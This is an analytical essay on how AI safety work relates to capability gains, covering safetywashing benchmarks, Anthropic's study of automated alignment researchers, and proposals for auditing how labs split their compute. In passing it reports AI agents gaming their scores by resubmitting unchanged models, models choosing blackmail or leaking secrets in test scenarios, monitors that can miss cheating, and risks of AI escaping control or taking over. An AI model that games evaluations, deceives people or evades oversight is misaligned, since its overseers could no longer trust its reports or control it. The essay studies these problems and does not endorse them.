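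The 40% line is a convention and shouldn't carry much weight. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%, even if the models are treated as independent evidence. They aren't fully independent, since eight came from a single family, Qwen 1.5. Results near the line are uncertain, but 80% and −67% are clearly different.

A benchmark's subject does not predict whether larger models will do better on it. They do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong, but did worse on sycophancy, which tests how a model behaves. The choice of metric can also make a large difference. For calibration, the Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had one of 20.1%.

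Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also counts the remaining uncertainty, which in the simplest case is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it is more accurate, and its developer could report the difference as better calibration.

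Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks could mislead in this way. They give three causes of safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want favourable publicity, and researchers describe their work in the terms that grant-makers reward. They want developers of new safety benchmarks to publish how strongly scores correlate with capabilities.

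### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation across models does not show whether a particular project raised capability. For example, models that were better at detecting unusual inputs also tended to be more accurate, so a project that improved only detection would look suspicious because of its benchmark, even though it did nothing for capability. Conversely, a team could improve resistance to attacks, which has a low correlation with capability, by a method that also makes the model much better at reasoning.

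OpenAI's raters preferred a small model with human-feedback training (RLHF) to one more than a hundred times its size without it, so the training had a large effect. Yet among the 26 chat models, general capability largely predicts the ranking on MT-Bench. The two results are compatible because all 26 had already had training of this general kind, so comparing them can't show how much that training helped.

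The right way to judge a single project is to test the same model before and after the change, on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that researchers would keep doing it, because earlier researchers proposed similar controls and later ones moved away from them. They prefer benchmarks that a developer can't improve just by training a larger model. Outsiders still need the before-and-after scores to judge a particular project, but usually only the company has both versions of the model.

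A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP reverses the score on a knowledge test, so the model with the fewest correct answers ranks as safest. Ren and colleagues consider this score hard to misuse because a developer could not improve it by training a larger model, but a weak model can rank first without any safeguards.

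Some critics would dispute the choice of benchmarks. The study counts QuALITY, for example, as a test of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. But researchers on that problem use its questions to test whether a person can get reliable answers with an AI's help. The study found that a model's own score on the questions mostly measures capability, but this does not show that research on supervision methods is also capability work. Ren and colleagues reply that much of this research has in practice turned into improving models' answers.

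They also conclude that safety researchers should work on something else if larger models will solve a safety problem anyway. This is a sensible way to set priorities. But a problem that will disappear in three years can still hurt people in the meantime, so a company that works on it now isn't necessarily safetywashing.

### Newer measurements

The models evaluated in *Safetywashing* are long out of date. The strongest chat model it tested was Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, and the main analysis left out closed models such as OpenAI's. Two teams published related measurements in 2026, though neither repeated the method exactly.

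Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose scores were unreliable or bunched together. They grouped the rest by what each was supposed to test and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not, even when their makers used the same word for what they were measuring. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings were more closely related to those on capability benchmarks than to one another.

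This supports the main claim in *Safetywashing* with newer models, and the pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and BBQ is often the only bias result that companies include in their recent announcements.

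The later study also found that benchmark format had an influence, which the earlier study had not separated out. Whether two benchmarks used the same format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they claimed to measure the same thing. So part of the 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA may come from its multiple-choice format, which it shares with several capability benchmarks. When models wrote their own answers and had to be both truthful and informative, the correlation was 72.9%, which suggests that format is only part of the explanation. The MT-Bench result is harder to explain by format, because MT-Bench uses an AI judge and the twelve capability benchmarks do not.

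In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and its headline score rewards finding the unsafe ones. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

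They also found that small samples can be badly misleading. With seven models, two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off between them. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. One of R-Judge's measures had a correlation of 0.85 with a common knowledge test among the first nine models, but 0.16 among twenty. A claim that a safety benchmark does or doesn't track capability is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many models were tested.

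The link between capability and safety also varied with the kind of safety. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks, but they were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety in those scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models but −0.16 among 40, so it may be weak or absent. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Models of similar general ability from different companies also had different safety scores. Wang and colleagues ran each model once and call their analysis exploratory, but the result suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability.

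### How much side effect is acceptable

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much capability gain is acceptable from a safety project. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. They reason that many people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers who need a more capable model can wait for others to build it and have enough other work to do in the meantime.

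The usual objection is that this rule would reject very good bargains. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of extra capability, and another takes the same effort and yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. The strict rule favours the second. But if a unit of capability does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1. The first is better unless X is more than 9. (The units are imaginary, and nobody has a reliable way to measure X.)

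Critics of the strict rule also think the harm is usually small. By one rough estimate, if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, because they would not be trying to speed it up and progress depends heavily on computing power. Defenders of the rule answer that a group's share of the workforce is a poor guide to its influence, because some ideas matter far more than others. RLHF came from a handful of safety researchers and ended up in nearly every commercial chatbot.

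People also disagree about what counts as a capability gain. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, so almost any work that makes a model more honest or robust will also make it more valuable. If added value counts, hardly any useful safety research would pass the strict rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this problem by counting only general abilities such as reasoning and planning. That definition is easier to test, but it would miss much of what RLHF did in 2022, when OpenAI's models gained little on academic tests but became far more useful to customers.

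A company could let outsiders check its position by stating, before a project starts, the safety gain it expects and the capability gain it would accept, and then publishing both results for the same model. OpenAI published before-and-after results for RLHF in 2022, including the academic tests on which its models got worse. But it had not said beforehand how large a gain in usefulness would be too large, so outsiders had no limit to hold it to when ChatGPT came out that November.

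## AI systems that do alignment research

Several AI developers plan to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. These developers expect models to improve faster than people can study them, so safety research will fall behind unless it speeds up too. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help with alignment research as much as they already help build their successors. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

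An AI agent that can form a hypothesis, write training code and run an experiment can use those abilities to make a model more honest or better at mathematics. Outsiders can at least ask how many people work on a company's safety team, but a count of its safety agents would be less informative, because the company can move an agent from one kind of research to the other by changing its instructions.

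A single experiment can count as both safety work and capability advancement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who will supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weakly supervised model and a fully trained one, compared with 23% for human researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic later used this result as evidence that AI can do AI research in general. That is a fair reading, but it uses a safety result as a measure of capability.

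### Anthropic's August 2026 study

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks could already measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that someone has disguised |
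| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
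| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success and misses the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got its scores from a separate program. It could read the other agents' results and build on them. The rules banned training on benchmark questions and copying answers from a stronger model.

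The main measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark would have closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43, so an agent gained little by neglecting one benchmark.

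According to Anthropic's announcement, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to score well on particular tests. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of them became a reported result, but the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8 and could have missed other cases.

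### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues warn against directly comparing the people's scores with the agents' scores. The people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing a score, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

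Anthropic's chart for deception overstates the agents' lead over the human researchers. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people. According to the announcement's text, the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human idea, so that idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The study is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

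### Whether the study measured general ability

The study measured general ability mainly to catch losses. Every method had to pass three tests: 300 questions of general knowledge (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows precise instructions (IFEval). A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's, so a method that made the model more capable would have passed.

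The check was weak even at catching losses. According to an appendix to the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on a test and still pass. With the reported methods, general knowledge scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten failures. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

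None of these drops was large enough on its own to fail the check, but together they are stronger evidence, because all ten runs showed a drop. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, that would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. The results are not fully independent, since the ten runs used only five different models. Still, the announcement's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve capability, which is closer to the evidence.

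The small models probably became safer and slightly worse at following detailed instructions, which is hardly capability advancement. The more likely advance is in what Anthropic's staff and agents can do. They now have a working system that proposes, tests and improves training methods with little human guidance, and nothing in its basic loop is specific to safety. Someone could rerun it with mathematics benchmarks in place of the deception ones. The study did not test this, so it doesn't show how well the system would do. Anthropic has published the code, so outsiders can repeat the safety experiments or adapt the system to other goals.

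### What the developers report about themselves

Two sets of company figures from September 2026 describe how far AI has automated research in general. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

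OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work people delegated to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

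Both companies report on themselves, using methods they are still developing. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself worries about using AI to judge AI-produced work. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Outsiders have few alternatives because information on the subject comes almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

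Neither headline figure separates safety research from capabilities research. The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development. OpenAI divides its agents' work by phase, such as designing, building and analysing, and a safety project goes through the same phases as any other. OpenAI also lists catching "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training" among the steps that must all go right for capabilities to advance. By that account, an agent that only finds misbehaviour can still remove an obstacle to a more capable model.

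### Which research AI will automate first

Many people who study the use of AI for alignment research fear that AI will speed up capabilities research first, because capabilities results are easier to score. An agent can find out within hours whether a program runs faster or a model solves more mathematics problems. Some alignment questions can be checked this way, but others have no known answer to check against, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had a real chance to escape control.

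*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, and that neither people nor AI agents can reliably spot the errors in them. Developers could therefore be confident that an unsafe system was safe, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work. A summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives several reasons why AI might make this worse. When agents work hard to satisfy human reviewers, for instance, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among people.

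AI could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research if easily scored tasks take up more of the time in capabilities research. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AI makes every easily scored task ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If such tasks take up 80% of the time in capabilities research, that research becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. If they take up 50% of the time in alignment research, it becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast.

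One reply is that capabilities research has fuzzy parts too, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large training run. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This reply narrows the difference between capabilities and safety research but probably doesn't remove it, because a bad decision about capability usually shows up in the next model's scores, while a bad safety argument may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

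*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more hopeful reply. Developers could first automate the experimental part of alignment research, then use it to test and improve methods for checking the rest. For example, agents might run thousands of trials of a technique for supervising work that people can't judge unaided, using questions whose answers the experimenters know but have hidden. But a technique that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them.

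The August study supports the first half of this reply by showing that agents can do useful experimental work on alignment. But it provides little evidence about the fuzzy part, because Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make experiments slow, and they warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" as a result.

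Companies also have some control over the order, since they can assign more agents to safety or delay using a new model for capabilities research. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power in Anthropic's AI research overall, but about 12% of the computing power in the part that AI drove. This could mean that safety research was more automated than the rest, or just that large training runs count towards the total but not towards the AI-driven part.

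### Methods that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can repeat most of the August study because its models, benchmarks and code are public, but not the experiment closest to commercial practice. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, and used only about 2,400 training examples.

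Anthropic's announcement describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The paper compares it with two published procedures for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million human or synthetic comparisons, or roughly 125 and 580 times as many examples. Outsiders can check the paper's comparison but not the announcement's, because the production procedure is secret. The announcement also doesn't specify the unit of efficiency. If it is the number of examples, the production procedure would need about 36 million.

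Companies have a reason for this secrecy besides profit. An efficient method for training a model to be honest may need little change to train it to do other things, so publishing it could help rivals build more capable systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement.

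Redactions in alignment research, like other kinds of secrecy, are weak evidence of motive, but they can be better evidence of the research's effects. A company that withholds an alignment method because publishing it would speed up rivals is conceding that the method, or something close to it, is also useful for capabilities.

To let others test for transfer, meaning whether an alignment method also raises general ability, a company could release:

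- the code and training data for a version of the method that works on a small open model;
- scores for the same model before and after, on capability tests with enough questions to detect a gain or loss of a few points;
- the results of every method tried, including those it rejected;
- the results of giving the same agents the same time and computing power to improve a capability benchmark.

The last item would be the most informative about the agents themselves. If they closed 60% of a safety gap but 5% of a mathematics gap, the company could reasonably describe them as specialised safety researchers. Similar results on both would suggest that they are general research tools. This item might also be the most useful to a rival, so the company could show it only to an independent evaluator.

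A company could let outside testers query both versions of a commercial model without giving them the model files or the training data. The testers could then measure whether the model had become more capable, but they would have to take the company's word that only the alignment method had changed.

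## Accounting for AI developers' compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of its compute, the processing used to train and run AI models, which is often counted in chip-hours. Outsiders can check that share only if they know what the company counted and what total it divided by. The promise still seemed easier to check than a statement of good intentions, because a chip-hour spent on one project is not available for another.

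### The 20% promise

According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", over four years. The words "to date" make a large difference. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, and the team had a fifth of the 2023 stock to itself for all four years, the team would have used less than 4% of the compute the company ran in that time, rather than 20%.

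Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his staff had sometimes been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Researchers at every AI company want more chips, so a complaint about a shortage is weak evidence alone. Several people describing the same refusals is stronger evidence, though less so if they all came from the same team. A published record of chip-hours could have shown how much compute the team received.

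Anthropic took a step in that direction by putting safety's share of its research compute at about 6% for one week of July, but Gan points out that this figure relies on best-effort labels. He also quotes an investor filing in which Anthropic wrote that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor today would find a large pool of chips with only rough records of what each one was used for.

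### Logs, labels and an auditor

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to start keeping those records. Lifland made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (10 November 2026). He wants AI companies to "pace" their work, meaning to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability, and thinks almost any rule for doing so needs verified accounts of compute. If a regulator bans large training runs, for example, a company could do one on chips the regulator doesn't know about. An auditor therefore has to check that the disclosed chips are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others.

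A week later two of Lifland's colleagues published a detailed design. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how many chip-hours the job used, who started it, on what type of chip, and with what code or data. If an AI agent started the job, the log shows which agent.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that contribute to capabilities and those that do not. They also estimate how much compute sat idle.
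3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The second step requires a common unit, since companies own many generations of chips. A company might do its capabilities research on 100 new chips and serve customers on 100 old ones that are half as fast. Research would then use 67% of its compute, but the company could report 50% by counting all the chips equally. For this reason, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

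They also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the "non-capabilities" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category is mislabelled, the sample has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%. Sampling every two weeks would soon raise that chance, but a reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

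Companies would make the first disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law already requires. Dean and Larsen would like to move the disclosures into financial reports or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible, because executives who misreport there face real liability. As a side benefit, they expect that a chief executive who has to sign the figures will want someone inside the company to check them first.

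The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and running models, among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. But that division no longer separates capability work from other work. When a company's own AI agents write code for the next model, the chips are running a finished model, just as they are when it answers a customer. Only the log records who asked for the work and where the output went.

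### The accounts of an invented company

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with two hypothetical sets of compute shares. The first shows a company racing ahead, and the second shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds training | 2% | 1% |
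| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1% is the difference between the 20% they give for all capabilities work after the change and the 19% for research. They describe the output that feeds training as part of serving customers, but the columns add up to 100% only if it has its own row.)

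The company moves 46 percentage points of its compute away from capabilities, with 32 going to customers, seven to other research and seven to the classifiers. Safety research could therefore nearly triple, but most of the freed compute goes to ordinary commercial work. That should make the change easier for a company to accept, because customers pay for that work.

The "before" column is plausible for a leading developer. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and that Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. He calculates from Anthropic's own accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But these figures measure spending rather than chip-hours, and the research totals include some safety work without separating it from capabilities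 research, as the new disclosures are meant to do.

### What counts as a capabilities activity

Sorting the log requires a definition of capabilities activities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) begins with the requirements for one. A limit on the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to label a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

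As they point out, a regulator could meet all three requirements by counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition because companies could use the compute outside the limit to improve safety, and because giving outside users access spreads both the models' power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes, among other things, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would drop one or both of these exceptions if they caused too many disputes.

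They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to determine whether an activity really improves capabilities. They would count doubtful cases, because wrongly including a harmless project undermines the accounting's purpose less than wrongly excluding one that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

Dean and Larsen give a list that helps to apply this. Their capabilities category covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Applied to four invented projects, the two texts together give roughly these labels:

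| Project | Likely label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new chatbot on people's rankings of its answers | Capabilities | The chatbot becomes more useful as well as safer |
| Removing dangerous biology from the next model's training data | Capabilities | Data filtering is on the list |
| Testing a finished model for deception | Not capabilities | The test finds faults and does not improve the model |
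| Fitting an existing model into a bank's help desk | Not capabilities | It is narrow product development |

The biology project is probably a false alarm, since a model that has never read about dangerous pathogens is if anything a little less capable. But filtering data for safety uses much the same tools as filtering it for quality, and an auditor would struggle to tell them apart in a log. Westover and Sheffield accept mistakes like this one. The deception test could become part of training if the developers use its results to decide how to train the next version.

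The texts don't make it entirely clear how much research must benefit capabilities before its compute counts. Dean and Larsen count compute with "any positive capabilities effects" in one place, but exempt research whose side effects are "minimal" in another. Many useful safety projects would be exempt under the second standard, but almost none would be under the first. They say the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to greatly help capabilities, but companies would argue over the difference if it determined whether they were over a limit.

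The exemption for small jobs is convenient but may be the weakest part. The roughly 1,600 half-hour attempts in Anthropic's August study of automated alignment research used only about 800 chip-hours, not counting those needed to run the agents, while one research job in Dean and Larsen's made-up log uses 96,000. The exemption would let an auditor ignore the study, even though the company could use the same system for other goals.

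### How accurate, and how much slower

Publishing a share commits a company to little, but a cap gives it a reason to misreport, because it can keep using any chip-hours it relabels. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be reliable under that incentive, but they think further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead.

The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reports. An auditor with that margin could easily confirm a fall from 64% to 19%, but could not tell whether other research had received 4% or 2%. Disclosures this accurate would be good evidence that a company had slowed down, but poor evidence that it had kept a promise about safety research.

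The two main dangers Dean and Larsen see are work on computers left out of the company's accounts and capabilities work labelled as something else. Either could happen without dishonest leaders. Staff who know that compute under one label is scarce will tend to describe their projects to fit another, and each description may be defensible. (Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for it.) A group inside the company could also hide work from the company's leaders. The proposal asks companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, so that any false statement would at least be unambiguous.

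In the blog post announcing the design, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

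Gan's formulas offer a rough check. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so halving compute cuts the pace by about 30%. He also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, which reduces the effect of capping the share used for capabilities. If a period of rapid progress would last 18 months with capabilities at 66% of compute, as in the invented company, a 15% cap would stretch it to about 27 months, a delay of nine months. A 20% cap, as in the illustration, would cause a delay of about seven months. These delays are roughly comparable to a year, but they don't independently support that figure, since Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. A company whose research depends more heavily on compute would lose more time.

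### When safety research also advances capability

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his model to work out who should give up compute for safety research. In the model, a laboratory divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of control of AI. It may reduce customers' service only by a certain amount and may not delay any stage of progress by more than twelve months.

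In the model, safety research slowly builds up knowledge that makes every later danger smaller. How fast it does so depends on the safety share:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The model sets the rate of safety progress to 1 when safety work gets 5% of compute, and half of that progress is what a laboratory learns anyway, for example from watching the models it has already released. Doubling the share to 10% therefore raises the rate by only about a fifth. One policy in the model triples the share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers, which raises the rate by 36% and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If the laboratory also does more of the safety work early, when the knowledge protects more of what follows, the probability falls to 51%. The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project example, so these results are not estimates of how dangerous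 AI is.

Gan then lets the regulator fix the shares without knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 possibilities he tries, safety compute does nothing for capability, and the best fixed rule is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than a rule chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, safety compute also advances capability, and the gap can reach 5.9 points under the main assumptions.

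Capability gains make such a difference because they change how much service is lost under the policy. If safety research also speeds up progress, customers get better models sooner, and less service is lost than the regulator planned. A regulator who knew this could have chosen more safety research from the start. Knowing whether safety research spilled over into capability would reduce the worst case to zero, at least among the rules that Gan compared, whereas knowing only whether it was effective would leave the worst case at 5.9 points.

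This is an argument for paying someone to find out which safety projects advance capability. But it assumes a regulator who welcomes faster progress if the danger is no greater. Someone who wants to slow AI down to gain time for laws and treaties would count that faster progress as a loss. Gan also treats the classification as free and never wrong, and he measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces danger, which nobody can yet quantify.

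The model also shows that in the cases with side effects, even a perfect audit of chip use would not tell the regulator how safety research affects capability. To find that out, an auditor would have to examine the resulting AI models.

### Limiting results or risk

Some people would rather limit what models can do and let companies decide how to use their chips. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, for example, has proposed limits on measured model performance. Such a rule would spare regulators most arguments about whether work counts as safety or capability research, because a model that scored too high would exceed the limit whether its developers had been working on honesty or mathematics. Similarly, a country with more than a tonne of nerve agent has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever it wanted the agent for.

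Abilities are harder to measure than tonnes, though. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Safety benchmarks already give different rankings depending on their format, and a company under a limit would want its models to do badly on the test. Setting the limit is hard too. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using well-behaved AI systems to watch over the others. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set one.

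Lifland also points out a weakness in any rule that restrains only models, which is that a company's researchers can keep finding better methods while it waits to train its next model. When the rule is relaxed, the company applies them all at once and capability jumps. Unused methods can also leak or be stolen. A limit on measured performance has the same gap if it applies only to models that exist, because an untested training method has no score. A cap on research compute would also slow the search for new methods.

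Regulators could also act on an overall judgement of risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this would create good incentives. Companies could agree to use algorithms ten times less efficient but safer, because that would lower everyone's risk rating, and they could advance when they had strong evidence that it was safe. But the ratings would be subjective. An incompetent government might misjudge them, and a malicious one could use them to punish companies it disliked. Officials would find chip-hours harder to manipulate, though they are a cruder guide to danger.

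The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would combine the two approaches. Regulators would first set a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then encourage any company that crossed it to move resources from the riskiest research to other uses. The same authors write in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that those uses would include making further automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI. They think AI research is moving towards full automation but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be, so they want to prepare the policy before deciding whether to use it. The threshold would only postpone the classification problem, since officials would still have to decide which research was risky and which made automation safer.

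### A treaty on kinds of research

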